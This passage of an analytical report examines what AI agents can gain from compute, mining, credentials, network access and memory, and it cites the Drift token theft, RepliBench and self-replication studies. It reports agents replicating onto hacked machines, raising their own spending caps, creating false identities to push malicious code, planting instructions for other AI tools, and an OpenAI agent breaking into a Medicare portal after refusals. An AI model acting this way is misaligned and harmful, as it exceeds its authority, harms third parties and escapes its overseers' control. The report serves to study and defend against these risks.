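The figures are higher for Pearl, a coin whose network went live in late April 2026, months after the ROME paper (Tom's Hardware, *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush*, 2026). Pearl's mining puzzle is a large matrix multiplication, the kind of arithmetic AI models use. In Basu's model, an H100 earns 2.15 coins an hour, worth $1.63 at the June price of $0.76. That is 9% more than the lowest rent he assumed, $1.50 an hour, but only 39% of the median rent of $4.18.

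| Estimate for one H100 | Earnings per hour | Share of $2.74 rent |
|---|---|---|
| MiningBoard, May 2026, selling mining power to others, before electricity | $0.03 | 1% |
| Kryptex, one-year average, after electricity | $0.08 | 3% |
| MiningBoard, August 2026, Pearl, after electricity | $0.28 | 10% |
| Basu, June 2026, Pearl, modelled | $1.63 | 60% |

Basu's model seems to overestimate earnings, judging by his own test run. He mined for about eight hours on several rented RTX 3090s, paid about $5.70 in rent, and received 1.2477 coins, worth $0.95 at the June price. At the rents he paid, $5.70 bought between 20 and 34 card-hours, for which his model predicts 5 to 9 coins. He received less than a quarter of even the lower figure. A short run can understate earnings if the mining pool pays late, but the $1.63 in the table looks like an upper limit.

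High mining profits fade because the network shares a roughly fixed number of coins among all miners, so new miners keep joining until the next one would barely break even. Basu estimated that by June, Pearl was paying miners $1.63 million a day against costs of about $1.54 million. Tom's Hardware reported that daily revenue from an RTX 5090, a top gaming card, had fallen from $33.80 to $17.19, and by August MiningBoard listed a daily profit of only $2.90. Competition therefore pulls mining income towards the running cost of the cheapest suitable cards, while an H100's rent reflects what AI companies will pay for it. Exceptions are brief, such as Pearl's late-May peak of $1.70 a coin, when Basu's model has an H100 earning about $3.66 an hour, more than twice the cheapest rent.

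In the three-task example, an agent that mined to buy the $50 dataset would need 625 H100-hours at Kryptex's rate, or 26 days on one card. If it could resell GPU time at $3 an hour, it would need only 17 hours. An agent that mined to buy more compute would do worse, because 100 GPU-hours of mining would buy back only three or four. The motive that Oramas gives ROME is therefore hard to reconcile with these prices, though a model can misjudge them. Mining makes sense only for an agent that values control more than quantity, since the owner can switch off a training server more easily than it can recover coins from a wallet, or for someone who collects coins from machines that someone else is paying for. That is why thieves mine on stolen compute at rates that would lose money for anyone renting it.

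### From money to compute to copies

An agent can use money to rent compute and compute to run copies of itself, which may earn more money. This loop is the main reason safety researchers study compute and money together. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute built a set of tests around it, *RepliBench*, which splits self-replication into four abilities: getting the model's weights, installing a working copy on a new machine, obtaining money or compute to run it, and keeping it running without humans regaining control.

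*RepliBench* contains 86 tasks in 20 families and uses simulated services where possible. In one task, an agent had to open an account with Amazon's cloud service. In another, it had to set up copies of itself on a network of machines, and each copy then had to do the same. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks.

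That is a lenient standard. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 6.7% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten. An agent can easily retry filling in a form on a cloud provider's site, but a failed attempt to copy weights out of a guarded system might alert the system's owners and end the effort.

The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and sending cryptocurrency. Every model failed the identity check, which shut them out of ordinary banking unless a human helped, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The institute tested each step separately, so failing an essential step was evidence that a model could not replicate, but passing every step would not have proved that it could. Some models declined tasks on ethical grounds or stopped once they noticed the simulation, so the scores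 may understate what they could do.

Prices also limit the loop, in a way the tests didn't measure. A copy running on one H100 at $2.74 an hour costs about $66 a day, so $500 with no income lasts just over a week. Even if the copy could mine at full speed while running itself, which it can't on one card, the extra $0.08 an hour would add less than six hours. To keep running, it must earn its rent from paid work. At the average x402 payment of 26 cents, that takes about 250 sales a day, before any other costs. To multiply, it must earn more than its rent. A copy with $1 an hour left over would need 19 days to save a week's rent for a second copy, and the two might then compete for the same customers.

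RepliBench's results are now out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites the institute's later finding that measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. The 2026 paper tested the whole sequence rather than separate steps. Openly downloadable models completed it against simple targets, copying themselves onto machines they had broken into, and the leading commercial models did so much more often. There is no rent to pay on a stolen machine, so the arithmetic above no longer limits the copy. However, the machine's owner can find the copy and wipe it, and the most capable models may need far more hardware than most machines offer.

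*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a separate test of how long a copy of an agent can hold on to compute that someone else wants back. An automated process periodically shuts down some of the agent's running services to reclaim the machines. In an earlier version of the test, the agent could keep its service available simply by enlarging it in place.

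## Credentials and what they unlock

An agent rents a GPU through an account with a cloud provider, and anyone else who can log in to that account can use the machine or switch it off. A credential fits in a line of text and takes almost no resources to hold. Its option value depends almost entirely on what the holder can do in the system it unlocks.

### Passwords, keys and tokens

A password gives access to everything its account can do and works until someone changes it, though many sites also require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. An API key gives software similar access to a service through its application programming interface (API), the part built for other programs to use. The program sends the key with every request, usually without a second proof, and the key generally works until someone deletes it.

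Tokens allow narrower access than passwords. If a company's chat agent uses an employee's password to enter sales enquiries in the customer database, it can do everything that employee can, and nobody can cut it off without also changing the employee's password. Most large online services therefore support OAuth, a standard for connecting one application to another without sharing a password. An employee logs in to the database and approves the connection, and the database issues the agent two tokens. The agent sends the access token with each request. It covers only what the employee approved and often expires within hours. The refresh token doesn't give access to data itself, but the agent can exchange it for a new access token whenever the old one expires, sometimes for months, without anyone logging in again.

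A short-lived access token gives little protection if the refresh token is stored beside it. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, makes this point in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* and counts such a refresh token as a long-lived secret.

### Four properties of a credential

The scope of a credential determines its generality, and its lifetime limits its storability. It also matters whether the credential works away from the machine it was issued to. Most tokens work for whoever presents them, so an agent can keep using one after moving to another computer, but a thief can use it too. Some credentials can also obtain others, a kind of convertibility that can make them useful for tasks in systems they were never meant to open.

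| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Works on another machine? | Obtains further credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute read-only token | One set of data | Ten minutes | Usually | Only if the data contains some |
| Refresh token | Whatever the user approved | Often months | Sometimes | Yes, access tokens of the same scope |
| Inbox that receives password resets | The mail, and any account that resets through it | Until the owner withdraws access | Depends on the login | Yes, for each linked account |
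| Administrator key | Nearly everything in one system | Until someone deletes it | Usually | Yes, new users and keys |

The ten-minute token has almost no option value. Suppose the login in the three-task example were such a token, and the record task, if it came, would come at a random moment in the next 30 days. The token would have a 1 in 4,320 chance of still being valid then, so its option value would fall from 1/3 to about 1/13,000.

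A refresh token lasts far longer than an access token, so an agent that holds one can keep working for months, but only within the scope the employee originally approved. Many services also require the application's own secret before they accept a refresh token, so a copy of the token alone may be useless.

An email inbox works like a credential because many websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, says an agent with access to an inbox could reset the passwords for its owner's banking and shopping accounts. If an inbox is linked to 20 accounts, and each has a 2% chance of being needed for the next task, then a login to one account has a 2% chance of being useful for that task, while the inbox has up to a 40%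 chance.

The inbox will usually be worth less than that because each reset changes the password, so the owner can't log in and may look into why. Banks often ask for more than an emailed link. Company help desks have the same weak point, and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, recommends that companies temporarily put every password reset through a manual identity check, such as a live video call, when the threat is heightened.

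*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of the ten models tested raised their own spending cap on an agent wallet in at least one run when they could also read the owner's inbox.

An administrator key lets its holder create spare logins. In the earlier example, a login was worth 1/4 because an administrator might cancel it. A second login with the same, independent risk would raise the total to about 0.31, since at least one of the two would survive 15 times in 16. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an administrator who finds one suspicious login will usually look for others.

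A login to a cloud account can also be almost as useful as money. In the most expensive agent incident Thakker had seen this year, agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. That is nearly $14,000 an hour, enough to rent about 5,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour each. Cloud providers generally bill afterwards, so an agent can spend this way without any money of its own. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents copied models onto other machines largely by using credentials they had obtained.

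### The Drift theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. To pass on what it learns, it connects to a company's other software, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections, and thieves stole them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the thieves were AI agents, but the tokens belonged to a working agent, so the theft is a good test of how useful such credentials are beyond the agent's own job.

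The breach began months earlier with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store software code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that, according to the company, attackers had access to the account between March and June 2025. They then got into the part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) where Drift ran and took its customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft kept deployment secrets, the credentials software uses to install new versions of itself, on GitHub, so losing control of GitHub meant losing control of AWS. This also exposed customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, although most of them probably thought of Drift simply as an approved app.

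Google threat-intelligence analysts Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, from at least 8 August to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce systems. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Larsen put the number of potentially affected organisations at over 700, and his colleague Tyler McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attackers access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

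The tokens gave access to records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. A user's record could include a name, job title, email address and phone number. The support cases included thousands of old ones, which a chat agent that passes on sales enquiries hardly needs.

The attackers then searched the data for more credentials, which Larsen and colleagues judged to be their main purpose. They looked for AWS access keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data. These credentials don't belong in a customer database, so someone who valued the Drift tokens by their stated scope would have missed much of what the attackers wanted.

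Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, reported that customers seeking help with a fault had sometimes pasted keys or logs into support messages, much as an agent might leave a password in its own notes. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services. If the 700 organisations had held even ten such secrets each on average, the thieves would have collected 7,000 credentials through one GitHub account. None of the published reports gives an average, and Cloudflare probably held more than most because its customers write to it about technical settings.

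The tokens' scope did limit the damage in one place. The attackers also took tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues found that these tokens gave access only to the individual accounts connected to Drift. Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025) lists Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services whose tokens the attackers obtained.

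It is less clear how useful the harvested credentials were afterwards. When the theft became public, Mandiant had not seen anyone use them. From late October, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier of software that connects to Salesforce. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) suggests that this theft exposed more than 200 organisations. According to TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*, a member of the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed that secrets from the Drift theft had let the group into Gainsight. If that is true, the attack spread from one supplier's customers to another's in about ten weeks. But the claim may be unreliable, because extortionists benefit from seeming to have wide access.

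### How well credentials keep

Credentials are arguably a poor reserve. They expire, their owner can cancel them in seconds, and each works only on the system it was issued for. An agent with $50 can still spend it after changing jobs, but its old employer's logins will probably stop working. The Drift theft partly supports this. The attacks stopped on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, and a Cloudflare customer's token that the attackers tested on 9 August was already invalid.

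But cancellation only helps if someone knows there is something to cancel. The attackers had finished copying Cloudflare's support cases three days before Salesloft cancelled the tokens, and Cloudflare didn't hear about the theft until 23 August. It replaced the 104 tokens in those cases between 26 and 29 August, so the attackers had held any that still worked for at least nine days.

A forgotten credential can keep working for years. In June 2026 an attacker broke into Klue, which sells software for researching business competitors, with a credential that Klue had given a third party for a limited pilot in 2022. Klue had never decommissioned it, according to Datadog Security Labs. The credential led to customers' tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and several other services, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. NHI Management Group counted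 at least eleven companies that had confirmed by 25 June that the breach affected them, while an extortion group claimed 195.

The tokens that the attacker took from Klue lasted only briefly. Datadog first saw unusual activity on 11 June, and by 13 June Klue had cancelled every customer's tokens. A credential seems to stay usable until somebody does something unusual with it, and then not for much longer. One kept for emergencies is therefore closer to a single-use resource than a lasting one. Such credentials have been plentiful. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes a series of campaigns between mid-2025 and mid-2026 that abused trusted OAuth connections.

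A credential that works on only one system is less limiting for an agent with specialised work. An agent that spends all day updating sales records, for example, would use a Salesforce login for nearly every task.

### Present usefulness without the option

An operator can deliberately give an agent credentials with less option value. Suppose an agent handles requests that each concern one of ten company systems and take about five minutes. With ten permanent keys, the agent can handle any request, but it can also enter all ten systems at any other time. Now suppose that a separate program, the issuer, waits for each request and then gives the agent a ten-minute token for the one system involved. The agent can still complete every request, but each token opens only that system, and only until the token expires. Whoever controls the issuer now has the option to decide later which system to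 open.

Issuing tokens on request doesn't limit an agent's options if the issuer grants whatever the agent asks for, because an agent that can get any token within a second, for any reason it gives, has the same options as one that already holds them all. The issuer has to check each request against a task that someone other than the agent has set.

Narrowly scoped credentials can allow an agent to do some steps of a task but not others. In Thakker's example, an agent that sorts support tickets can read the queue but can change only where a ticket goes and how it is labelled. An agent that works on a company's servers can propose a change and test the plan, but applying the change requires the same review as a human's. When an agent acts for an employee, Thakker would have each request carry both identities, so that the agent can do only what both it and the employee may do.

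A short token lifetime offers limited protection by itself. The attackers copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so a ten-minute token would have been enough for that step. But they had spent more than four days beforehand counting records and learning how the system worked, and a ten-minute token would have interrupted that preparation unless they could keep obtaining new ones.

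A stolen token is much less useful if it works only from approved places. Okta, which sells login software, describes in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) how attackers tried to use a stolen Drift token to get into its Salesforce system. The attempt failed because the system accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta also recommends binding a token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that it won't work from anyone else's machine. Neither restriction hinders an agent that stays where its operator put it. Restricting addresses is manual work for the operator, though, and needs support from every supplier involved, as CyberScoop reported.

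A proxy keeps the credential away from the agent altogether:

1. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a credential.
2. The proxy checks which agent is asking and whether it may make this request.
3. The proxy adds the credential and forwards the request to the service.
4. The service replies, and the proxy passes the answer back.

Thakker recommends using a proxy with short-lived credentials. The proxy makes a leak less likely because the agent gets its answer without receiving a credential it could copy, save for later or pass to another agent. The short lifetime limits the harm if a leak happens anyway. Some services accept only permanent API keys, and for those he sees a proxy as the only way to keep the key from the agent. Circle's *Agent wallets* apply the same principle to payments, since the agent can spend from the wallet but never sees the pieces of the key that controls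 it.

A proxy can hide a credential from an agent by adding it to the agent's requests, but if it does this for any request, the agent can still misuse all the access the credential grants. If every agent shares one credential, nobody can tell from the service's logs which agent did what. And if the vault that stores the secrets is on the agent's own machine, the agent may still be able to read them.

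Thakker also warns that a proxy concentrates authority. Salesloft was in a similar position in 2025. It held tokens for hundreds of companies, so the thieves who reached that one store did not have to break into each company separately. An operator who moves ten keys from an agent to a proxy gives thieves less reason to attack the agent but more reason to attack the proxy.

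## Network access and the resources that depend on it

An agent with no network connection could have money, passwords and a rented GPU but be unable to use them. A payment has to reach a seller, a password has to reach the system it opens, and a rented GPU is usually in someone else's building.

### Grades of access

Operators can choose among roughly five grades of access, and the makers of coding agents often ship one as the default.

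An agent without network access works with whatever is already on its machine. It can still fix a bug in a program, summarise a folder of reports, or run a model on the machine's GPUs.

With cached search, the agent searches copies of web pages that a search company saved earlier. Its queries go to the search company, never to the websites. It can learn how a tax rule works this way, but not the current price of a seat on tonight's flight, because the stored price may be days old.

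An agent that reads live pages gets current prices, but it contacts the websites directly. Reading a page can send information out, because the agent must request the page by its web address, and that address can contain text. If a dishonest page tricked the agent into requesting an address containing a customer's name, the owner of the site at that address would find the name in the site's logs.

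An agent that can send data only to addresses its operator has listed can fill in forms, make payments and change records at those sites. With unrestricted network access, it can contact any computer on the internet and open accounts at services its operator has never heard of.

The grades can be mixed. An operator might allow reading everywhere and sending to three sites, for example.

Each task in the three-task example requires the agent to send something: a payment to the dataset's seller, a payment to a GPU provider, or a correction to the record. If the agent holds both the $50 and the login, its resources are worth the following at each grade.

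| Grade of access | Value of the $50 and the login |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Cached search | 0 |
| Reading live pages | 0 |
| Sending, with only the record system listed | 1/3 |
| Sending, with all three sites listed | 1 |
| Unrestricted traffic | 1 |

A list that covers all three sites is as good as unrestricted traffic, just as permission to spend was as good as cash when it covered everything the agent needed. Unrestricted traffic is better only for tasks the operator didn't foresee. If there were a fourth, equally likely task of ordering a $20 item from an unlisted shop, the list would be worth 3/4 and unrestricted traffic would still be worth 1.

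### Why a connection can't be saved or sold

An agent can't save unused connection time for later, just as it can't save unused GPU-hours, and it can't reserve future access the way it can reserve GPUs. If it expects to go offline, it can download material first. But it has to guess what it will need, and it can download only things to read, so it still can't pay a seller while offline.

A connection is also hard to sell, because it is tied to a particular machine and its owner's rules. The nearest thing to a sale is relaying, in which the agent passes on a customer's traffic so that it seems to come from the agent's address. People pay for this, usually to disguise where they are. But the customer needs a connection to reach the relay, so the customer is buying a different address, not access to the network.

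An offline agent can't buy network access, even with $50, because it can't reach a company that sells it. The ROME agent opened a connection to an outside computer, but only from a server that already allowed some outbound traffic.

The person reading the agent's output can partly substitute for network access, for example by buying a dataset when the agent asks for it, though this is much slower.

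Network access is also easy to revoke. An operator can end it by changing one firewall rule, and the agent has nothing left over.

### Dividing the credit among complements

The agent in the three-task example had network access from the start. Suppose instead that it starts with nothing, and that its operator can give it a connection, $50 in cash and the login. The three tasks are still equally likely. The cash is useful for two of them and the login for one, but neither works without a connection.

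The connection is worth 0 if the operator adds it first, because the agent has nothing to use it with. It is worth 1 if the operator adds it last, because the agent goes from completing no task to completing any of them. Subtraction is correct in both cases, but the value it gives the connection depends on the order in which the operator adds the resources.

One way to get a single value for each resource is to average what it adds across every order in which the resources could be acquired. Three resources have six possible orders. The average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

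| Order of arrival | Network adds | Cash adds | Login adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, cash, login | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Network, login, cash | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Cash, network, login | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Login, network, cash | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Cash, login, network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Login, cash, network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

A shorter calculation gives the same numbers. Each task needs exactly two resources, so the method splits the task's 1/3 equally between them, 1/6 each. All three tasks need the network, so it gets 3/6. Two need cash, which gets 2/6, and one needs the login, which gets 1/6.

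The values for cash and the login depend on how likely each task is. If the record task has probability 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, cash falls to 0.2 and the login rises to 0.3. The network stays at 1/2 for any probabilities, provided that every task needs the network and one other resource. The network would get all the credit for a task that needed nothing else, such as checking a live price, and none for a task the agent could do offline.

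Shapley proved that his average is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the value of the whole set. A resource that never adds anything must get nothing, and two resources that always add the same amount must get equal shares. If the total value is a sum over separate tasks, each resource's share must be the sum of its shares in those tasks.

These conditions are reasonable for dividing credit, but the average may not suit an operator because it treats all six orders as equally likely, and operators rarely equip agents in random order. If the network connection always comes first, it is worth nothing, while cash is worth 2/3 and the login 1/3.

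The result also depends on how one counts the resources. If the login needs a password and a code from a phone, and we count these separately, three resources share the record task and each gets 1/9. The password and phone together get 2/9 instead of 1/6, and the network falls to 4/9, although the agent can do the same things as before. Adding a substitute also changes the shares. If ten GPU-hours at a cloud provider joined the original three resources, cash would fall from 1/3 to 2/9, because it would no longer be the only way to do the computing job, and the network would rise to 5/9.

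An operator deciding what to take away from a fully equipped agent should look at the loss from removing each resource, not the average. Removing the network lowers the value by 1, removing the cash by 2/3 and removing the login by 1/3. These losses add up to 2, although the whole set is worth only 1, because each task fails if either of its two resources is missing. Network access also ranks first by this measure, with a larger lead over cash than in the average.

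### Live internet in 122 test runs

In the example, the connection makes existing resources usable, and it can also help an agent obtain new ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK body that developed *RepliBench*, observed this in July 2026 during a routine test of agents' hacking skills.

The test used cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing a new range with an existing one by running seven models 122 times in total, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that isolated it from the institute's other systems, but it had open internet access to download tools. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block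 dangerous activity, to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created false identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, and it sent messages and files to real people. Agents also planted instructions where they expected other people's AI coding tools to find them, and one left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge.

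The agents gained several of the resources that they had not been given:

- Credentials, in the form of accounts on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that agents in later runs found the login details and reused them.
- A crude form of memory, because the public messages were still there when later agents looked.
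- Contact with people, although the maintainer refused the code.
- A moment's use of another computer. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from the technical report, which shows that an outsider who suspected the code ran it in a sealed environment, to which the agent briefly had access.

These gains did little to help with the task. The diagram shows that the agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of its challenge, so getting the maintainer to accept the code probably wouldn't have brought it closer to a solution. AISI says that the most serious attempts failed and that it has found no resulting real-world harm. The accounts were more useful to later agents, which could skip signing up, than to the agent that made them. An agent with a different next task might have found more use for them.

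None of the agents broke out of its virtual machine or tried to. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, concludes that the agent's available capability was "broader than its intended authority". Bhushan, who designs authorisation systems for companies, separates this from cases where an agent defeats the controls around it. In Kreps's formula, the capability is the whole menu and the authority is the set of items the operator would accept. The formula values the menu by its best item, even if the operator would have ruled that item out.

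Here, though, the instructions did not state the limits of the agents' authority. AISI acknowledges that it did not tell the agents to keep away from real people or to avoid using the open internet in this way, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In a number of runs, the instructions also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs agents behaved this way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

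The agents needed to download tools, which takes much less than unrestricted internet access. A list of approved download sites would have removed most of the unneeded access, but perhaps not all of it, because GitHub is an obvious source of tools and also where the agents opened accounts and posted messages. To prevent this, an operator would have to allow downloads from GitHub but block anything that changes the site. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. It is now building them into its cyber ranges and will require staff to justify internet access each time.

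As with the stolen Drift tokens, nobody could cut off the access until somebody noticed the misuse. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice unusual data leaving a test machine until 28 July. The team then stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because there was no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

These results are not a reliable rate for agents in general. The tests ran with the filters off and the internet open, a configuration the public can't use, and Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the targets were real. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no such actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in one run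 out of ten would have about a 39% chance of not misbehaving in nine runs. The runs were also not independent, because agents in later runs picked up what earlier ones had left.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The AISI agents used a network connection to collect things that might help them later, whereas an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in June 2026 was looking for information to finish its existing task.

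The company had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where researchers can get aggregate figures but not data on individual patients. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got in anyway and retrieved both public and non-public files.

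OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had kept any access. So a connection the agent needed only to look things up also let it write to a government server.

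The agent seems to have gained little. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI described the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The portal was separate from the systems that handle claims and payments, and the agent apparently found no credentials there, so it had nothing it could use to get into other systems. The Drift thieves, by contrast, searched customer records for keys to other systems and found them.

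Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) describes three other episodes from May and June that the research organisation Transluce investigated. In each, agents probed a website for weaknesses after ordinary requests had failed, and Transluce saw no evidence that any probe succeeded. Transluce linked only two of the episodes directly to OpenAI's agents. In one of those two, involving the health institute, the agent obtained a file that was already public.

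Disclosure took much longer than the intrusion. The dates below are in Australian time, so the intrusion falls on 19 June, although most reports give 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
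| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 22 September | OpenAI and Services Australia hold their first technical call |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the incident and another month to report it. Neither the company nor the government stopped the agent while it was in the portal, and Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had also missed it.

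Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said the monitoring had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. Albanese has accepted the recommendations of a rapid review, which include mandatory reporting of such incidents.

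The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence about the products people can buy. OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Such behaviour seems rare, given only a handful of incidents among so many runs, but reviews like these can miss cases, and both companies were checking their own models.

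## Persistent memory and what an agent can keep between tasks

An agent that loses its network connection still has whatever it wrote to disk. Memory seems easy to keep in reserve because a file costs almost nothing to store and doesn't expire the way an access token does. It helps with a later task only if the contents are still true and the agent can find the right entry in time.

### Four places to keep information

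A language model doesn't retain earlier conversations by itself. On each call, it works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, which holds the instructions, recent messages and tool results. Apart from what the model learned in training, nothing outside the window affects its next step.

On a long job, an agent can write notes to a file and read them back when its context window fills up. Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, tracked its cash this way. Some software saves entries when a session ends and makes them available to the agent in later sessions, so a returning customer doesn't have to give his address again. Several agents can also read and write the same entries.

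| Where the information is | How long it lasts | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the window fills or the run ends | One run of one agent |
| Notes within a task | Usually until the task ends | The agent doing the task |
| Memory between sessions | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Later runs of the same agent |
| Shared store | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Every agent with access |

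Only shared stores and memory that persists between sessions help with future tasks. An agent's private notes can become a shared store by accident. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes agents in training that wrote notes into shared systems, often as memory for themselves. Other agents came across the notes, sometimes inferred that other agents were present, and began using the same place to collaborate.

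### Writing, finding and discarding entries

Memory systems differ mainly in what they write down and what they throw away. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, rebuilt five common designs so that they could compare them on the same tasks:

- Full replay saves the transcript of every earlier session and puts all of it back into the context window.
- Retrieval also saves everything, but fetches only the entries whose meaning is closest to the current request.
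- A rolling summary is a single text that a model rewrites after each session.
- A fact store holds items such as a customer's address, which a model extracts from the conversation. A new value replaces the old one.
- The hybrid combines the fact store with retrieval.

Full replay and retrieval never discard anything. The summary loses whatever the model leaves out when it rewrites the text, and the fact store loses old values. Some other systems score their entries and delete the low-scoring ones.

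### Storage in place of repeated work

An agent that has stored a result doesn't have to work it out again. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate how much work this saves, using a mathematical model called the Language Model Agent Machine. The machine has a context that holds at most C items and a persistent memory that holds at most S. A language model call can use only items in the context, so the agent has to copy a stored item back into the context before using it. They hold the language model's ability fixed, so any difference in the work required comes from how the surrounding software handles information.

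One finding concerns a job made of two chains, each with n steps. In the first chain, each step builds on the result of the one before. Each step of the second chain needs the result of the step before it and one result from the first chain, taken in a shuffled order. With eight steps, the order is 1, 5, 3, 7, 2, 6, 4, 8.

Suppose the agent starts with the first result and stores each new one. It needs seven calls for the first chain and eight for the second, 15 in total. If it keeps only the first result, it has to start again from there after the fifth result to get the third, and again for each of the second and the fourth. The first chain then takes 22 calls instead of seven, and the total rises to 30.

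Zhao and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the smallest possible number of calls for this job is

n² / (C + S) + n

With n = 4,096 and a context of eight items, an agent that can store all the results needs 8,191 calls, while an agent with no storage needs at least 65,664. Doubling n would double the calls needed with storage and roughly quadruple those needed without it. Because context (C) and storage (S) appear only as a sum, storage can substitute for a longer context window, though it requires some copying. The shuffled order makes this job unusually hard without storage, so storage would save less on most tasks.

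The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 maths problems, where each problem needed the previous answer. A chain took 35,124 input tokens on average when every call included the whole history, and 3,217 when each call included only the answer it needed and a second call checked the result. The agent solved all 70 chains the second way and 67 with the full history, though the checking may explain the small difference. When the whole chain went into a single call, the agent used 1,311 tokens and solved 65. Saving tokens is worth less where a provider charges little for text it has recently processed. On a separate set of chains, reusing such text cut the advantage from elevenfold to about threefold.

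### What memory adds to performance

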